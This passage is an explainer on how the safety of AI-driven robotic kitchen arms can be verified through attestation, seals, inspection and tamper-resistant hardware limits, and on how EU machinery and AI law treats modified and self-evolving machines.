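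1. As the arm starts, trusted start-up code calculates a hash of each program, model file and settings file. A hash is a short number that serves as a fingerprint, and changing even one digit in a file almost certainly changes it.
2. A security chip stores the hashes.
3. The verifier sends the chip a new random number.
4. The chip signs the hashes and the random number with a secret key that never leaves it.
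5. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hashes with a list of approved versions.

The random number prevents a modified arm from resending an earlier answer. If the hashed files include the settings, the extra zero in the speed limit changes the hash, and the verifier can detect the change remotely.

However, the chip can't detect that a brake has worn down or that the cook has bought a longer knife. It also can't prove that the computer it belongs to is the one that controls the motors. The verifier needs physical evidence for these points, such as seals on the case and inspections:

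| Method | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signed software | Someone with the key approved the file, and nobody has changed it since | Whether the file is safe, current or in use |
| Hardware attestation | A particular chip recorded approved files and settings at start-up | The state of the brakes, tools and room, and any later change the chip does not record |
| Sealed parts | An intact seal makes it unlikely that anyone has opened the part | Changes outside the seal, such as a knife taped to the gripper |
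| Inspection | What the inspector saw and measured that day, such as the braking distance | Changes after the inspector leaves |

Inspecting only a sample of the arms leaves further uncertainty. If inspectors choose 300 of the 10,000 kitchens at random and find no altered arms, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1 percent are altered, which could still mean almost 100 arms. If only one arm were altered, they would have to visit 9,500 kitchens to have a 95 percent chance of finding it.

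Signatures and attestation are established techniques for computers, but stronger protection for AI models is still under development. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on consultations with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry and government. Its top ten priorities include hardware that protects a model while it runs, a tamper-proof module for storing its weights, and procedures for auditing AI systems. Some of the paper's contributors work for companies that could profit from this agenda. Because the agenda concerns computer security, someone would still have to measure the arm's braking distance even if every priority were carried out.

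### Hardware that enforces its own limits

In *Provably safe systems*, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro propose hardware that detects tampering and operates only while it meets stated conditions. Their examples include chips that stop working unless they keep receiving permission, chips that work only in certain places, and robots that shut down automatically if they harm someone.

In the kitchen arm, a chip inside each motor could block any command that called for more than a fixed force. Every copy of the arm would then have the limit, and loading a different AI model wouldn't remove it. The idea is most persuasive here because the chip would only have to measure the motor's current and compare it with a number.

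More ambitious conditions depend on information that the chip can't fully check. A chip that works only in certain places needs accurate location data, and somebody might feed it a false position signal. A robot that shuts down after harming someone needs a way to detect harm, and the shutdown comes too late for the first victim. If a patient-lifting robot lost its permission to operate because of a network fault, it would need a safe way to put the patient down before shutting off.

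Tamper detection has to work against people who have the machine and plenty of time. A proof about the chip covers only the kinds of attack included in the proof's physical model. The owner could also leave the chip intact and replace the whole motor with an ordinary one. To prevent that, every important part would have to check the others, or the law would have to restrict the sale of ordinary motors, which is hard to imagine because they are also used in washing machines.

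These weaknesses matter less for accidents than for deliberate misuse. Most owners won't rebuild a motor, so a built-in force limit would still protect many people from a faulty update or a mistaken setting.

### How European law treats a changed machine

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), or Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. It excludes motor vehicles that have their own safety law, and household appliances that fall under the rules for electrical or radio equipment. So it may not cover a robotic kitchen arm in a home but could cover one in a canteen.

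The Regulation deals with later changes through the notion of a "substantial modification". A physical or digital change counts as substantial only if it meets all of these conditions:

- Somebody makes the change after the machine has gone on sale or into use.
- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- It requires new guards or protective devices that involve changing the existing safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

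Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties. If the canteen fits the arm with a much longer knife that the maker did not plan for, and has to connect a new hand sensor to the safety controller, it must reassess the arm and declare that the arm meets the requirements. A private owner who modifies a machine for their own use is exempt.

This legal test covers fewer changes than an engineer would recheck. The heavy pot raised the arm's stopping distance from 1.57 to 2.62 metres, so the earlier check no longer applied. But if the canteen can correct this by changing one existing setting, without adding a guard or sensor, the change would probably not count as substantial. A change that the manufacturer planned doesn't count either, but the manufacturer's original risk assessment must include foreseeable hazards from any intended learning or other evolution of the machine.

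A manufacturer can't assess a system by itself if machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" performs a safety function; it has to involve an outside body. The Regulation offers three routes. The outside body can examine the type, after which the manufacturer ensures that every copy matches it; approve the manufacturer's whole quality system; or examine each machine individually. The outside body checks every copy only under the third route, and even that check can't cover what an owner does later.

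In the canteen, these rules would not apply to a model that only proposes how to cut carrots while a conventional safety controller protects people. They could apply to a trained hand detector that triggers the stop, depending largely on the meaning of "self-evolving", which the Regulation doesn't define in technical terms. The testing company Intertek (2025) expects the term to cover more than many engineers would assume. A detector that keeps learning in the canteen is clearly covered, but it is less clear whether the term includes one whose maker fixed its weights after training.

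The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, sets further duties for systems it classifies as high-risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties. For high-risk uses that the Act lists, they now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices, they begin on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

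Under the same amendment, most of the Act no longer applies directly to machinery. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these have to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French occupational safety organisation, says a manufacturer should then need only one assessment for a machine and its AI. Until those requirements apply, the canteen arm will fall under the Machinery Regulation's existing rules, including those on self-evolving safety functions.

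According to IBF Solutions, the EU recognised the 2025 robot standards on 7 September 2026, so manufacturers who follow them can presume they meet the legal requirements the standards cover. The EU did so under the old Machinery Directive, which the new Regulation replaces in January.

The postponed duties also exempt existing designs. If a manufacturer lawfully sells the first copy of a high-risk AI system before the duties begin, the European Union lets it keep selling the same type and model without meeting those duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A lift company that first sells an AI safety component in 2027 could therefore still install new copies in 2035, in buildings that didn't exist when it tested the first one.
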